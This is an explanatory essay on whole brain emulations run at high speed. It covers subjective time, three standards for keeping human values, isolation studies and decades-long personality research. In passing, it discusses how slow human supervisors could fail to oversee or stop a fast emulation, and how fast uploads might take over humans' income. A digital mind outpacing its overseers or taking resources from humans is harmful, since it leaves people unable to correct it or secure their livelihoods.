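# Accelerated human brain emulations and whether speedup preserves human-compatible values

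## What a fast emulation is, and what it would mean for it to keep human values

A whole brain emulation, also called an "upload" or "em", is software that reproduces the working of one person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. The donor is the person whose brain was scanned. Nobody has built an emulation of a human brain. If somebody did, its speed would depend on the computer rather than on biology, and on fast enough hardware the emulated person could live through a thousand years while one year passed outside. The question is what such a mind would care about by the end of that year, and whether people with ordinary brains could live alongside it or a million copies of it.

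The roboticist Hans Moravec brought the idea of moving a mind into a computer to a wide readership with his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson asked how uploading would affect wages, population and human values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether competition would preserve human values in his essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) laid out a technical roadmap and left ethics and social consequences for later. In 2010, Carl Shulman addressed the values of emulations directly in a January talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, and in a paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*.

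### From a brain to a program

Sandberg and Bostrom divide brain emulation into scanning, translation and simulation. In their roadmap's main approach, technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin sections and image each section under a microscope. Participants in the workshop behind the roadmap broadly agreed on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres can be 50 nanometres wide or less. Software then traces the neurons through the stack of images, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), sorts the cells into types and estimates how each part responds to its inputs. The result is a database of parts and connections. To run the emulation, a computer stores the current state of every part and repeatedly applies local rules that calculate each part's next state from its current state and the signals reaching it.

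Emulating a brain doesn't require understanding how the brain as a whole produces thought. Hanson compares it to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding the program. A good enough copy would have the donor's kindness or ambition without the builders having to identify those traits and write them in. But the builders would also have no separate list of values to inspect, so at first they would have to judge the emulation much as people judge each other, by its words and conduct.

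A brain model with no body would probably not stay sane for long. Sandberg and Bostrom cite research from the 1960s in which sensory or motor deprivation appeared to produce intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. A long-running emulation therefore needs a body, either a simulated one in virtual surroundings or a robot. The body model has to supply hormones and other signalling chemicals as well as sights and sounds, because these chemicals affect mood, and mood affects what a person wants. Hanson expected most early models with faulty hormonal regulation of emotion to go mad or attempt suicide.

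An emulation must also reproduce the brain's internal workings, not only its behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom write the brain's state at moment t as x(t), its inputs as I and its workings as an update rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). Outward behaviour is a function of the state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A program simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. To emulate the brain, it must also have the same update rule f, though it may label the states differently. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write in the diarist's style and repeat her opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it will most likely invent one. A fast emulation would spend nearly all of its existence in situations its donor never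 met, where an imitation is least reliable.

Even a true emulation would not do everything its donor does. Brains contain noise and very plausibly chaotic dynamics, so two runs from almost the same starting state soon differ in detail. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that the emulation stay within the range expected of the original if it were subject to the same noise. Any test of whether the emulation has kept its donor's values must allow at least that much variation.

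It is uncertain when emulating a human brain will be possible. Zanichelli and colleagues reported that, as of September 2025, researchers had complete wiring maps of the adult fruit fly's brain. The largest piece of human brain that researchers had reconstructed at the level of synapses was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and they had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. An article from the Allen Institute, *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, puts a human emulation a few decades away. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, raises a philosophical doubt about whether copying a brain's wiring would preserve a person's motives at all. He grants that a belief may plausibly be whatever plays a belief's role among other mental states, in which case copying the roles copies the belief. But he calls the same claim about feelings and motivational states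 "a much more tenuous proposition".

Asking about a fast emulation's values mostly means setting those doubts aside and assuming that the copy worked. Sandberg and Bostrom call the required level "individual brain emulation", meaning that the emulation's activity is more similar to that of the donor's brain than to any other brain's, and that it has most of the donor's memories and skills. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, mentions cruder copies that could do some human tasks while being alien in other respects.

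### Speed, copies and saved states

Once a mind is software, whoever controls the computer can change its speed, copy it, and save it to restore later.

An emulation's speedup factor, k, is the number of seconds of brain activity it simulates in one second of clock time. It depends on how quickly the computer completes its updates. If each update represents a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, a computer that completes ten thousand updates a second runs the emulation at the donor's own pace (k = 1), and one that completes ten million runs it a thousand times faster (k = 1,000). The factor can also be less than one, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run slower than a brain if computing power is the scarce resource. The hardware and signal delays between processors limit how high k can go.

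An operator copies an emulation by reading out its state and writing it into a second machine while the first keeps running. Hanson describes the two minds as identical at that moment and diverging afterward as they have different experiences. The copy is an adult with the original's full training, so nobody has to raise or teach it. Hanson's picture of an economy of copied workers depends on this.

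A saved state is a stored snapshot of an emulation. It can serve as a backup if the running version has an accident, or as the starting point for any number of identical copies at any later time. Shulman's account of self-sacrificing groups depends on saved states. They also allow a comparison that is impossible with biological people. An investigator could start up the snapshot from the day of the scan and compare its answers to moral questions with those of the version that has lived a thousand years since.

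The three powers can be used together. If two copies start from the same saved state, and one runs at human speed while the other runs at k = 1,000, then after thirty days the faster copy is 82 subjective years older than the slower one.

### Calendar time and subjective time

The passage of time for an emulation can therefore be measured in two ways. Calendar time is what clocks in the outside world measure. Subjective time is how long the donor's brain would have needed for the brain activity that the emulation has run through. At a steady speed, subjective time equals calendar time multiplied by k. If the speed varies, subjective time is the sum of the amounts for each stretch, with pauses counting as zero.

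| Speedup factor k | Subjective time in one calendar day | Calendar time for a subjective century | Subjective wait while a human talks for one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 10 years | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 36.5 days | 17 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 53 minutes | 1.9 years |

Two of Bostrom's examples can be checked against the formula. In a passage from *Superintelligence* reprinted in the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), he describes an emulation at a million times human speed doing a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Eight hours at that speed is about 913 years, so the figure is sound. He also describes a mind at ten thousand times human speed watching a dropped teacup fall toward the carpet for several hours. That is a little too long, since a one-metre fall takes about 0.45 seconds, or 75 subjective minutes.

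Subjective time measures the amount of brain activity, regardless of how eventful the time is. A century spent repeating one task still counts as a century, though it would presumably affect a mind differently than a century of wars and marriages.

### Three standards for keeping human values

Hanson uses "values" to mean "all preferences, desires, moral convictions, etc." This broad sense is useful because a change in what someone enjoys can matter as much as a change in what she thinks is right. People who talk about an emulation keeping human values may have any of three standards in mind, and Hanson's definition does not settle which one applies.

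The donor standard is the strictest. An emulation meets it if it wants what its donor wanted and would make the same choices for the same reasons. The donor would also have changed had she gone on living, so one could compare the emulation either with the donor on the day of the scan or with the person she would have become after the same stretch of life. The second comparison seems fairer for the first few decades, but after several centuries no one could check the result, because no human has lived that long. Existing scales don't cover such spans either. Zanichelli and colleagues classify models by how long they go on learning, and their top category is "years". At k = 1,000, an emulation lives through several years in a couple of days.

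The human-range standard is looser because it lets the emulation's values move away from the donor's, as long as they stay within the range that humans are known to have held. That range is wide. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States whose families averaged nine children for a century. The range also includes hermits, slaveholders and people who died for the honour of a regiment.

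Under the compatibility standard, an emulation has human-compatible values if living humans could be secure, and able to pursue what matters to them, in a world that contains it. Whether it meets that standard depends partly on how much power it has. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a guest essay about Hanson's later book on ems, warns that fast, copyable uploads could find a way to take all the income of biological humans, who would then die out unless the uploads chose to support them. If that is right, an upload might fail the standard merely by being as indifferent to living humans as most people are to distant strangers.

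An emulation can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. A faithful emulation of a donor who enjoyed hurting people matches the donor and lies within the human range, but living humans could not be safe around it if it had much power. An emulation of a vain and quarrelsome man might, after five hundred subjective years, lose interest in its reputation, family and old religion and work to protect people it has never met. It would no longer resemble its donor, but humans could live with it very well. An emulation could also leave the human range and still be compatible, for example if it cared only about a branch of mathematics that no human can follow but kept a promise to leave everyone else alone. An emulation that matches its donor on the day of the scan must fall within the human range, since the donor was human, but neither matching the donor nor falling within that range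 guarantees compatibility.

Which standard matters depends on a person's situation. Someone who hopes to survive death by uploading has reason to care about the donor standard, while someone who expects to share a planet with emulations has reason to care about compatibility. Shulman's worry about an emulation population with "quite inhuman values" is closer to the human-range standard, because he describes losing what intelligent life might have become.

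### Five possible causes of change

A fast emulation, or a population of them, could end up with different values for any of five reasons. Running the same brain model at a higher k might itself change what the mind wants, even with everything else equal. Experience changes people over decades and might change an emulation much more over centuries. Isolation from slower people could matter, since a mind that waits hours or years for a reply may stop being influenced by anyone running at a different speed. Errors in the emulation, such as a flawed model of how synapses learn, might shift its values a little more with each subjective year. Finally, selection among copies can change a population's values even if no single emulation's values change, if emulations with some values are copied or kept running more than others.

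Change in values within one mind or one culture is usually called value drift, and unlike selection, it doesn't require competitors. Selection is the main force in Hanson's economy, Bostrom's two scenarios and Shulman's groups of copies, while experience, isolation and error can each act on a single mind. These causes are hard to tell apart from outside because they tend to occur together. An emulation that has run at k = 1,000 for a calendar year has aged a thousand years, probably with little human company, on a brain model that nobody had tested for that long. Taking six cases in turn helps to separate the causes. The simplest case changes only the speed and excludes the other factors as far as possible.

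## One unaltered emulation run a thousand times faster

Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do what a human does, but faster, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the third chapter of his book. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation on fast hardware. In a passage reprinted in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. These figures are about right, since five seconds at that speed is about fourteen subjective hours and a four-hour afternoon is about four and a half subjective years. The emulation need not be cleverer than its donor, because with the same abilities it gets more work done before anyone outside can respond.

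Suppose operators make an accurate emulation of a woman who is kind, rather impatient and close to her sister, and set the speedup factor k to 1,000. Would the speed alone change what the emulation cares about?

### Why speed alone changes nothing

Under Sandberg and Bostrom's update rule, an emulation's next state depends only on its present state, x, and its input, u. With n counting the updates, the rule F gives

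x(n+1) = F(x(n), u(n)).

The formula does not include clock time. Suppose two copies start from the same saved state, x(0), one running at k = 1 and the other at k = 1,000. If both receive the same first input, u(0), both arrive at the same x(1), and their later states also match for as long as their inputs do. The fast copy reaches each state a thousand times sooner, but with the same memories, moods and preferences, so it makes the same choices. An operator could pause it for a year in the middle of a sentence, and it would finish the sentence when the computer resumed.

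If the brain model includes random noise, the two copies will match exactly only when both computers supply the same random numbers. Otherwise they may lead different lives, but speed doesn't change how likely each possible life is.

The argument has two premises. The first is that F is the same at both speeds. Simplifying the brain model to make it run faster changes F and may change the person. The second is that the inputs match, update for update, which requires surroundings that also run at k = 1,000. If the emulation lives in a simulated house, the computer must speed up the kettle, the daylight and the simulated body's digestion by the same factor, and the clock on the wall must show subjective time. The argument still holds when the emulation's actions affect the house and the house then affects the emulation, because the two together form one larger system with its own update rule.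 It would also cover a simulated town of ten thousand emulations, provided that everything in the town ran at the same speed and no messages went in or out.

Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, makes the same point about time in general: "If everything speeded up equally, there would be no change." People notice time mostly by how events change relative to each other.

The argument so far covers what the emulation would say and choose. Concluding that her experience would also be the same requires a further assumption, that conscious experience follows the brain's functions. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a philosophy thesis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a modest version of that assumption by imagining a simulated mind that runs slowly while someone talks to it. If its experience did not slow down along with its processing, it could experience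 the conversation before it took place, which seems absurd. A sceptic can still deny that a digital simulation is conscious at all, or hold that whatever produces the sense of time cannot run at another speed. Even if either objection were right, the emulation would go through the same sequence of brain states. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen disputes that subjective time is the right measure of how much a pain or pleasure matters. His argument concerns how to weigh a stretch of experience, and doesn't change the number of brain states in it or the choices they lead to.

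The argument compares equal amounts of subjective time. At k = 1,000, the fast copy goes through a month of brain activity in 43 minutes, has the same experiences the slow copy will have over the month, and ends in the same state. If the operators leave it running for the rest of the month, it will have decades more of experience, and any change in its values over that time will need some explanation other than speed.

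People outside the emulation may still find the change hard to accept. Sandberg argues that identity depends on the amount of change rather than the span of time, but he adds that the people around a person or an organisation may accept a gradual transformation but not the same transformation all at once. If an emulation mellows over forty subjective years, the change is gradual for her, but her sister sees it happen in about fifteen days.

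The argument also doesn't show that a fast emulation is as safe to live with as a slow one. If her values are the same at every speed, she meets the donor standard and the human-range standard as well at k = 1,000 as at k = 1. But compatibility also depends on what other people can do in time. Suppose the donor sometimes writes a furious letter at night and tears it up in the morning. The emulation does the same, but the eight hours between writing and regret take 29 seconds. If she instead sends the letter, or gives a computer a destructive instruction, no human can talk her out of it first. The same temper would therefore be more dangerous in her than in the donor. Supervisors who check on her once a day see her once every 2.7 years of her life. Sandberg calls such a difference in speed between a process and those who control it a "cybernetic gap".

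### A world that answers late

The second premise fails as soon as the emulation interacts with anything outside the simulation. If each update represents a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, and a telephone outside rings ten seconds after the two copies start, the slow copy hears it at update 100,000 and the fast copy at update 100 million, after nearly three hours of subjective time. From then on, the copies receive different inputs and can diverge because their experiences differ.

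| Event | Clock time | Subjective time at k = 1,000 | Subjective time at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light travels 15 km | 0.05 milliseconds | 0.05 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Light travels halfway round the Earth | 67 milliseconds | 67 seconds | 18.5 hours |
| A human speaks a short sentence | 3 seconds | 50 minutes | 35 days |
| A human sleeps for a night | 8 hours | 11 months | 913 years |
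| A human replies the next day | 24 hours | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |

In Bostrom's falling teacup example, an observer whose mind runs ten thousand times faster than a biological brain has time to order a replacement before the cup hits the carpet. At that speed, a one-day wait for delivery would feel like 27 years.

Some of this slowness is easy to work around. If a spoken sentence would last 50 subjective minutes, software can record it and play it back at the emulation's own pace. The emulation can also read, watch and listen to everything people have recorded. At a book a day, a library of a million books would last her 2,700 subjective years. But she can't get a quick answer from a living human. She could read all of an author's novels in a few subjective months, then wait subjective years for the author to reply to a letter about them.

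Sensing the physical world directly is also harder at high speed. Sandberg points out that a sensor that samples more often collects less light or sound in each sample, so the world seems dim and noisy to a fast observer. Machines also seem slow to the emulation, because a motor or robot arm still takes about as long to move.

Hanson wrote in 1994 that the world would seem more sluggish to a fast upload. Computers would seem slower too, so fast uploads would use them less. Communication delays would make the Earth feel bigger and space colonisation seem slower and more forbidding. Interest rates would seem lower. At 5 per cent a year, savings double in about 14 calendar years, which is 14,000 subjective years at k = 1,000. Hanson concluded that investing in the future would be less attractive "for a given set of values". He also expected market rates to rise if fast uploads came to produce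 wealth in proportion to their speed, so the effect depends on slow people still setting the pace of the economy.

His qualification about a given set of values matters when judging an emulation from outside. If a thrifty donor's emulation stopped saving, an observer might conclude that it had become reckless, but the donor might have done the same if her savings had taken 14,000 years to double. An observer could misread affection in the same way. Suppose the donor telephoned her sister every week. To call once per subjective week, the emulation would have to ring every ten minutes, which the sister would not tolerate. If it called once per calendar week, the calls would be 19 subjective years apart. Either way, the pattern of calls would be a poor guide to how much the emulation loved her. A fairer test would give the same choice, with the same delays, to a copy started from the original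 saved state.

### Company at the same speed

Sandberg observes that the slowest participant in any interaction sets its overall speed. He thinks this may give fast systems a reason to deal mostly with each other rather than with humans, much as people in organisations sideline a colleague who is slow to respond.

An emulation could slow down to talk to humans. In *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), emulations change speed by changing hardware. But during each hour she spends at human speed, her friends at k = 1,000 live through 42 days. She would presumably accept that now and then for her sister, but it's hard to imagine her doing so for most conversations with most people. The more she cares about her fast friends, the more she loses by missing that time with them. So even if she stayed just as interested in humans, she would probably end up spending time mainly with minds that run at her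 own speed.

Distance also limits that company. Hanson calculates that emulations at k = 1,000 must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, because the signal delay has to be shorter than their reaction time. Signals between two of them on opposite sides of the Earth would take at least 67 subjective seconds each way, or about 95 seconds through optical fibre, where signals travel at roughly 70 per cent of the speed of light. They could easily exchange written messages with that delay, but they could not hold a spoken conversation.

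At a million times human speed, the limits are much tighter. *Henson On Ems*, a post on Hanson's blog, discusses the writer Keith Henson's proposal that such emulations would form separate cultures, each inside a sphere 300 metres in radius. The radius keeps delays to at most two subjective seconds, and Henson estimates that a sphere would hold about 30 million people. Hanson warns that Henson's estimate of the space each em needs could be badly wrong. Even a tenth of that number would be a large city, so an emulation could be almost entirely cut off from biological humans and still have more neighbours than she could ever meet.

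Fast emulations could also have familiar surroundings. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom suggested that a fast mind might cope with the slow world by being very tiny or by living in a virtual world. Hanson had worked out in 1994 that a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall could move about 260 times faster than a full-sized one. An upload with such a body might live among miniature trees and houses, under an artificial sun that rose and set 260 times a day. He thought many uploads would want this "to avoid alienation".

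All this assumes that other fast minds exist. A single emulation has neighbours only if somebody pays to run them. Hanson expects that intelligent simulated characters would usually cost too much to include in virtual reality, so an emulation's companions would mostly have to be other emulations on equally fast hardware. He also imagines that some very fast individuals or small teams might spend their subjective lifetimes building one software system. A fast emulation could therefore live in a city, in a small team or alone.

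### Values and conduct in isolated people

Crews in simulated spaceflights are the closest comparison to a small team of sped-up emulations. In *Personal values and crew compatibility*, Sandal, Bye and van de Vijver (2011) studied six men aged 25 to 41 who spent 105 days in sealed chambers in Moscow during a simulated Mars mission in 2009. For the first 70 days, the crew could talk to mission control in real time. For the last 35, they planned more of their own work, and messages took 20 minutes each way. An emulation at k = 1,000 would experience a similar delay if it radioed the Moon, and it would live through the 105 days in two and a half hours of clock time.

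The men completed a questionnaire before, during and after the confinement. Each man rated how much he was like the people in 21 short descriptions, such as someone for whom it is important to be rich. The researchers used the ratings to score ten kinds of value and checked whether the crew's average scores moved steadily over six measurement times. The scores for three values fell, with correlations with time of −0.89 for achievement (personal success), −0.85 for universalism (tolerance and concern for all people and for nature) and −0.81 for benevolence (concern for people one is often in contact with).

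These correlations show how steadily the averages fell, not how far. With only six points in time, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to pass the usual test of significance, and the one for benevolence barely did. The researchers also connected some changes to particular events. Two men lost weight because they disliked the food, and mission control gave them a different diet from around day 45, which the others resented. Afterwards the crew attributed more tension to differences in benevolence and in hedonism (the pursuit of pleasure). Isolation made a quarrel over food matter a great deal, but the quarrel rather than the isolation may have made them value helping each other less.

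In *Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars*, Sandal and Bye (2015) gave monthly questionnaires to another crew of six during Mars-500, a 520-day confinement experiment. The crew's emphasis on benevolence again fell, as did their emphasis on tradition and stimulation, while self-direction (independent thought and choice) became more important to them. In the shorter experiment, the averages for tradition, stimulation and self-direction had moved in the opposite directions, but those changes could have been due to chance. The fall in benevolence is therefore the most consistent result across the two crews, which totaled twelve people. Sandal and Bye concluded that the Mars-500 crew had become less cohesive, and several members reported low mood and lack of energy in the last quarter.

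A fast emulation in a small team might well come to care less about its teammates too. The crews' experience applies less well to an emulation with thousands of neighbours, which can avoid people it dislikes and make new friends. The emulation's situation also looks worse than the crews' because its confinement could last much longer. At k = 1,000, Mars-500 would take twelve and a half hours of outside time, and an emulation might experience centuries of isolation without knowing when it would end. The volunteers knew when theirs would end, and Sandal and colleagues note that the men in the 105-day study could leave at short notice.

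The fall in universalism is more relevant to whether humans could live with a fast emulation, because universalism includes concern for people outside the group. The fall would be worrying if confirmed, but the evidence is a trend in the average for six men over three and a half months. None of the six is thought to have become a danger to anyone.

The crew's relations with mission control are perhaps more informative. Most of the men welcomed the period of delayed contact as calmer, and some called the reduced contact a relief. Sandal and colleagues also report, from earlier research, that isolated crews often become irrationally angry at the people monitoring them, possibly because it is safer to be angry at somebody far away than at a crewmate. A fast emulation would have more reason to be angry, because mission control was slow only due to the signal delay, whereas a human supervisor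 would also seem to her to think and speak a thousand times more slowly. If she came to see her supervisors as obstructive and stupid, that could affect how she treated humans in general, even if she had plenty of company of her own.

People who spend the winter at Antarctic stations face similar strains. Some of the research that Sandal and colleagues cite comes from there, including evidence on anger at outsiders and on the risk that crew members who don't share a group's values will become outcasts. They also cite Aspa Sarris, who found that Antarctic expeditioners were more satisfied with being at a station when they felt they fitted in with its culture. These findings concern how people get on in isolation, and they don't establish that a winter changes anyone's values. Part of the strain comes from cold and darkness, which an emulation in a simulated summer would not have to endure.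 The risk of exclusion is more relevant to emulations, because someone rejected by a group of six emulations would have nowhere else to go, just like someone rejected by a group of six at a polar station.

Solitary confinement is the closest human comparison for an emulation with no companions running at her speed. A prisoner in solitary spends 22 hours or more of each day without meaningful human contact. Suppose humans worked in shifts to talk to the emulation day and night, one at a time. They would produce 24 hours of speech in a calendar day, but she would live through a thousand days in that time. She would get 86 seconds of live conversation in each of her days, which is less than the prisoner gets.

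The comparison with prisoners is limited, because a prisoner also has a bare cell, little to do and no say in when he gets out, which makes it difficult to tell how much of the harm comes from the lack of company alone. The emulation could have a comfortable house, a garden and the million books. Her values might survive that kind of solitude better than a prisoner's sanity survives his cell, though nobody has tested it for longer than a human lifetime. Without even the house and garden, the danger is breakdown rather than a change of principles. Sensory deprivation seemed to impair people within a few days, which would pass in a few minutes at k = 1,000, so an operator could miss the whole decline during a short break.

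Other emulations running at her speed would remove most of this danger. If there were several thousand of them, with work to do and room to avoid each other, she would live in something like an ordinary town, except that letters from abroad would take years to arrive.

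## A mind that gains centuries of experience in a year

An emulation with good company would still grow older. If the donor was forty on the day of the scan, her emulation at k = 1,000 reaches a subjective age of 122 after thirty days, which matches the longest human life on record. By the end of the year she is 1,040, and the donor's life makes up less than 4 per cent of her experience. Even if the computer has run the brain model perfectly and she has never had to compete with a rival, she has had a thousand years of work, friendship, boredom and argument, any of which could have changed what she cares about.

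Nobody has observed a human over anything like that span. The closest evidence comes from longitudinal studies, which reassess the same people after some years. One of the longest covers 63 years, which the emulation would live through in 23 days. Most of these studies measure personality traits, meaning characteristic patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour, rather than values. The usual traits are the "Big Five": extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience, and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). Traits are not values, but the two overlap under Hanson's broad definition of values. For example, when someone becomes less agreeable over the decades, what they want from other people changes too.

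### Keeping one's rank and keeping one's level

Suppose a hundred emulations answer a questionnaire about kindness on the day of the scan and again after a thousand subjective years. Psychologists call the consistency of their ranking "rank-order stability" and measure it by the correlation between the first and second scores. If the emulations have all lost the same amount of kindness, their ranking is unchanged and the correlation is 1, even though the whole group might have become too callous to live with. If they have instead traded places at random, the correlation is about 0, but the group is as kind on average as before. Psychologists call a change in the average "mean-level change", and it can happen with or without a change in rank.

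Rank matters most for the donor standard, because an emulation that has moved from the kindest tenth to the cruellest tenth no longer wants what its donor wanted. The average matters more for whether a population of emulations stays within the human range and whether humans could live with it.

A correlation also gives a rough forecast for an individual. Let z be her first score, in standard deviations above or below the average. If the population's average and spread stay the same and the relationship is linear, her expected later score is r × z, with a spread of √(1 − r²) around it. A donor who is two standard deviations kinder than average would, at r = 0.6, have an expected later score of 1.2, give or take 0.8. At r = 0, the forecast is 0, give or take 1, the same as for a person picked at random, so knowing the donor no longer helps anyone guess what the emulation is like. The emulation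 would probably fail the donor standard, but she could still be well within the human range, provided that the average and spread had stayed the same.

### Fifty years of personality

Over a few years, most adults roughly keep their rank in personality traits relative to their peers. Roberts and DelVecchio's *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (2000) compiled 3,217 correlations from 152 longitudinal studies and adjusted them to a common interval of 6.7 years. The correlation rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.64 at age 30, then levelled off at about 0.74 between the ages of 50 and 70. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a later meta-analysis led by Wiebke Bleidorn, used studies published since 2005, with 178,503 participants in its analysis of rank-order stability. It also found that stability rises early in life, but it found little evidence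 of a further rise after 25.

Much of this research covers well-educated white Americans and western Europeans. In *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, Atherton, Sutin and colleagues (2021) questioned 1,110 Mexican-origin adults up to six times over 12 years. The correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.80, so these adults kept their rank about as well as those in the other studies.

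The correlations are weaker over longer intervals. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier study of 99 men who took the same personality test in middle age and thirty years later, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.74 depending on the scale. In another study, of Harvard graduates at about 22 and 67, the correlations were 0.20 for neuroticism, 0.19 for extraversion and 0.38 for openness.

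*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence on personality stability over half a century. It compares 1,795 Americans' descriptions of themselves in adolescence with their answers fifty years later. The average correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after a correction for measurement error. The correction matters because people answer a questionnaire somewhat differently from day to day, which lowers the correlation even if nobody has changed.

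Harris and colleagues studied a longer gap, 63 years. Teachers in Scotland had rated 1,208 pupils at about 14 on six characteristics, such as perseverance and stability of moods. At 77, 174 of the pupils rated themselves on the same six, and each asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. No characteristic showed a significant positive correlation between the two ages. Damian and colleagues object that the change of raters, rather than the passage of time, could explain the result. The Scottish data support their objection, because even at 77 the participants' ratings of themselves correlated only 0.26 to 0.48 with the ratings by people close to them. A teacher's rating from 1950 could hardly have matched the later ratings much better. When Harris and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for differences between raters, the correlation between the two ages for stability of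 moods was 0.26, but with a 95 per cent interval from 0.02 to 0.50.

The two longest studies follow people from adolescence, when personality is less settled. A donor would presumably be an adult, so these figures probably overstate how much her emulation's personality would change in its first fifty subjective years.

Average personality also changes with age. Over the fifty years of their study, Damian and colleagues found an average shift of half a standard deviation, mostly towards maturity, with people becoming calmer, more considerate and more responsible. Depending on the trait, between 20 and 60 per cent of people changed by more than measurement error could easily explain. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) combined eight panels from four countries, with 166,971 participants, to estimate how average trait levels change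 between ages 15 and 90. They estimated that conscientiousness rose by 0.48 standard deviations and agreeableness by 0.22, while extraversion fell by 0.78, openness by 0.54 and neuroticism by 0.40.

Extending those trends in a straight line gives absurd results. Conscientiousness would rise by 6.4 standard deviations in a thousand years, and extraversion would fall by more than 10. No questionnaire could record such scores, and the human trends aren't straight lines anyway. When Wright and colleagues added up every yearly movement in average conscientiousness, up or down, the total came to 1.91 standard deviations, four times the net rise. Some of that movement is probably noise in the yearly estimates, which can only add to the total. Maturation may also depend on events that don't keep recurring, however long an emulation lives. Damian and colleagues cite a review in which people became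 more agreeable and conscientious when they moved from school to college or work, and less neurotic when they started a first romantic relationship.

Most people underestimate how much personality changes. Wright and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime, and respondents rated the Big Five traits as more stable than nearly all the others. In panel studies, those traits changed about as much as self-esteem or life satisfaction, and sometimes more. The intuition that an emulation of a kind woman would surely still be kind after a few centuries is therefore poor evidence, because people already misjudge how much personality changes in seventy-five years.

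### What people hold important

Researchers have tracked people's values over shorter periods than their personality traits. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, which uses 11 years of data, found that most earlier longitudinal studies lasted between three months and three years. The two longest were German panels that ran for 18 and 26 years.

The correlations vary widely. *Personality over time* (2021), a historical review, reanalyses scores on the Allport-Vernon scale, an early questionnaire about values, and estimates ten-year correlations from 0.68 for social values to 0.90 for religious ones. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, the report on the German panels, describes a study of Australian adults in which two-year correlations ranged from 0.26 for power to 0.58 for self-direction. Values are unlikely to change more in two years than in ten,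 so the Australian scores probably contain more measurement error, and they are not good evidence that people's regard for power changes almost at random every two years.

These studies also show how much the effect of age depends on the historical period. In German data from 1990, 1992 and 1995, family values peaked at around 30 and had become less important by around 60. In the 2004 and 2008 waves, they again peaked at around 30 but then stayed fairly steady. Ageing seemed to affect Germans differently only about a decade later. A forecast based on the earlier data alone would have been wrong within fifteen years, and there is even less reason to trust one that covers a thousand.

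The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the scheme of ten basic values used in the Moscow confinement studies. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a 12-year Dutch study, lists three things that he says may change adults' values: events that affect a whole society, such as war or famine; the physical decline that comes with age; and life events such as marriage, parenthood and retirement. Older people tend to give more weight to security and tradition and less to novelty and personal success. If failing health causes this shift, an emulation, which need not decline physically, might never go through it. But the evidence comes mostly from comparing people of different ages at one time, so the pattern may instead reflect the different conditions in which they grew up.

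An emulation could be exposed to far more of the other two causes than any human, though she could partly choose which ones. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* also describes research on police trainees in England, in which people who already held certain values seemed more likely to develop them further during training. An emulation could spend four hundred years with work and companions that suited her, and by the end her original leanings might be much stronger, making her more like an exaggerated version of her donor than a random person.

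### Two curves for the next thousand years

To estimate how closely an emulation would resemble her donor after a thousand years, someone has to extend a curve far past the evidence. A simple formula for the correlation after t decades is

r(t) = s + (1 − s)f^t.

Here s is the part that never changes, and f is the share of the changeable part that survives each decade. The correlation eventually levels off at s, or falls to zero if s = 0. The table compares two pairs of values for s and f, chosen for illustration and not fitted to any study.

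| Subjective time | Calendar time at k = 1,000 | No lasting core (s = 0, f = 0.9) | Lasting core (s = 0.5, f = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.7 days | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50 years | 18 days | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 100 years | 37 days | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 years | 1 year | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The curves agree after ten years and are still close after fifty, but their long-run values differ greatly. For the donor who is two standard deviations kinder than average, the first curve gives her emulation an expected score of 0, the average, after a millennium. The second gives 1.0, so the emulation would most likely still be kinder than most people, though less kind than the donor.

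Fraley and Roberts (2005) showed in *Patterns of Continuity* that the same problem exists in real data. They took a set of adult correlations that averaged about 0.65 and found that two curves fitted them, one falling to zero and the other levelling off near 0.55. They argued that the size of any one correlation is little use for deciding which curve is right, and that only the pattern across many intervals can help.

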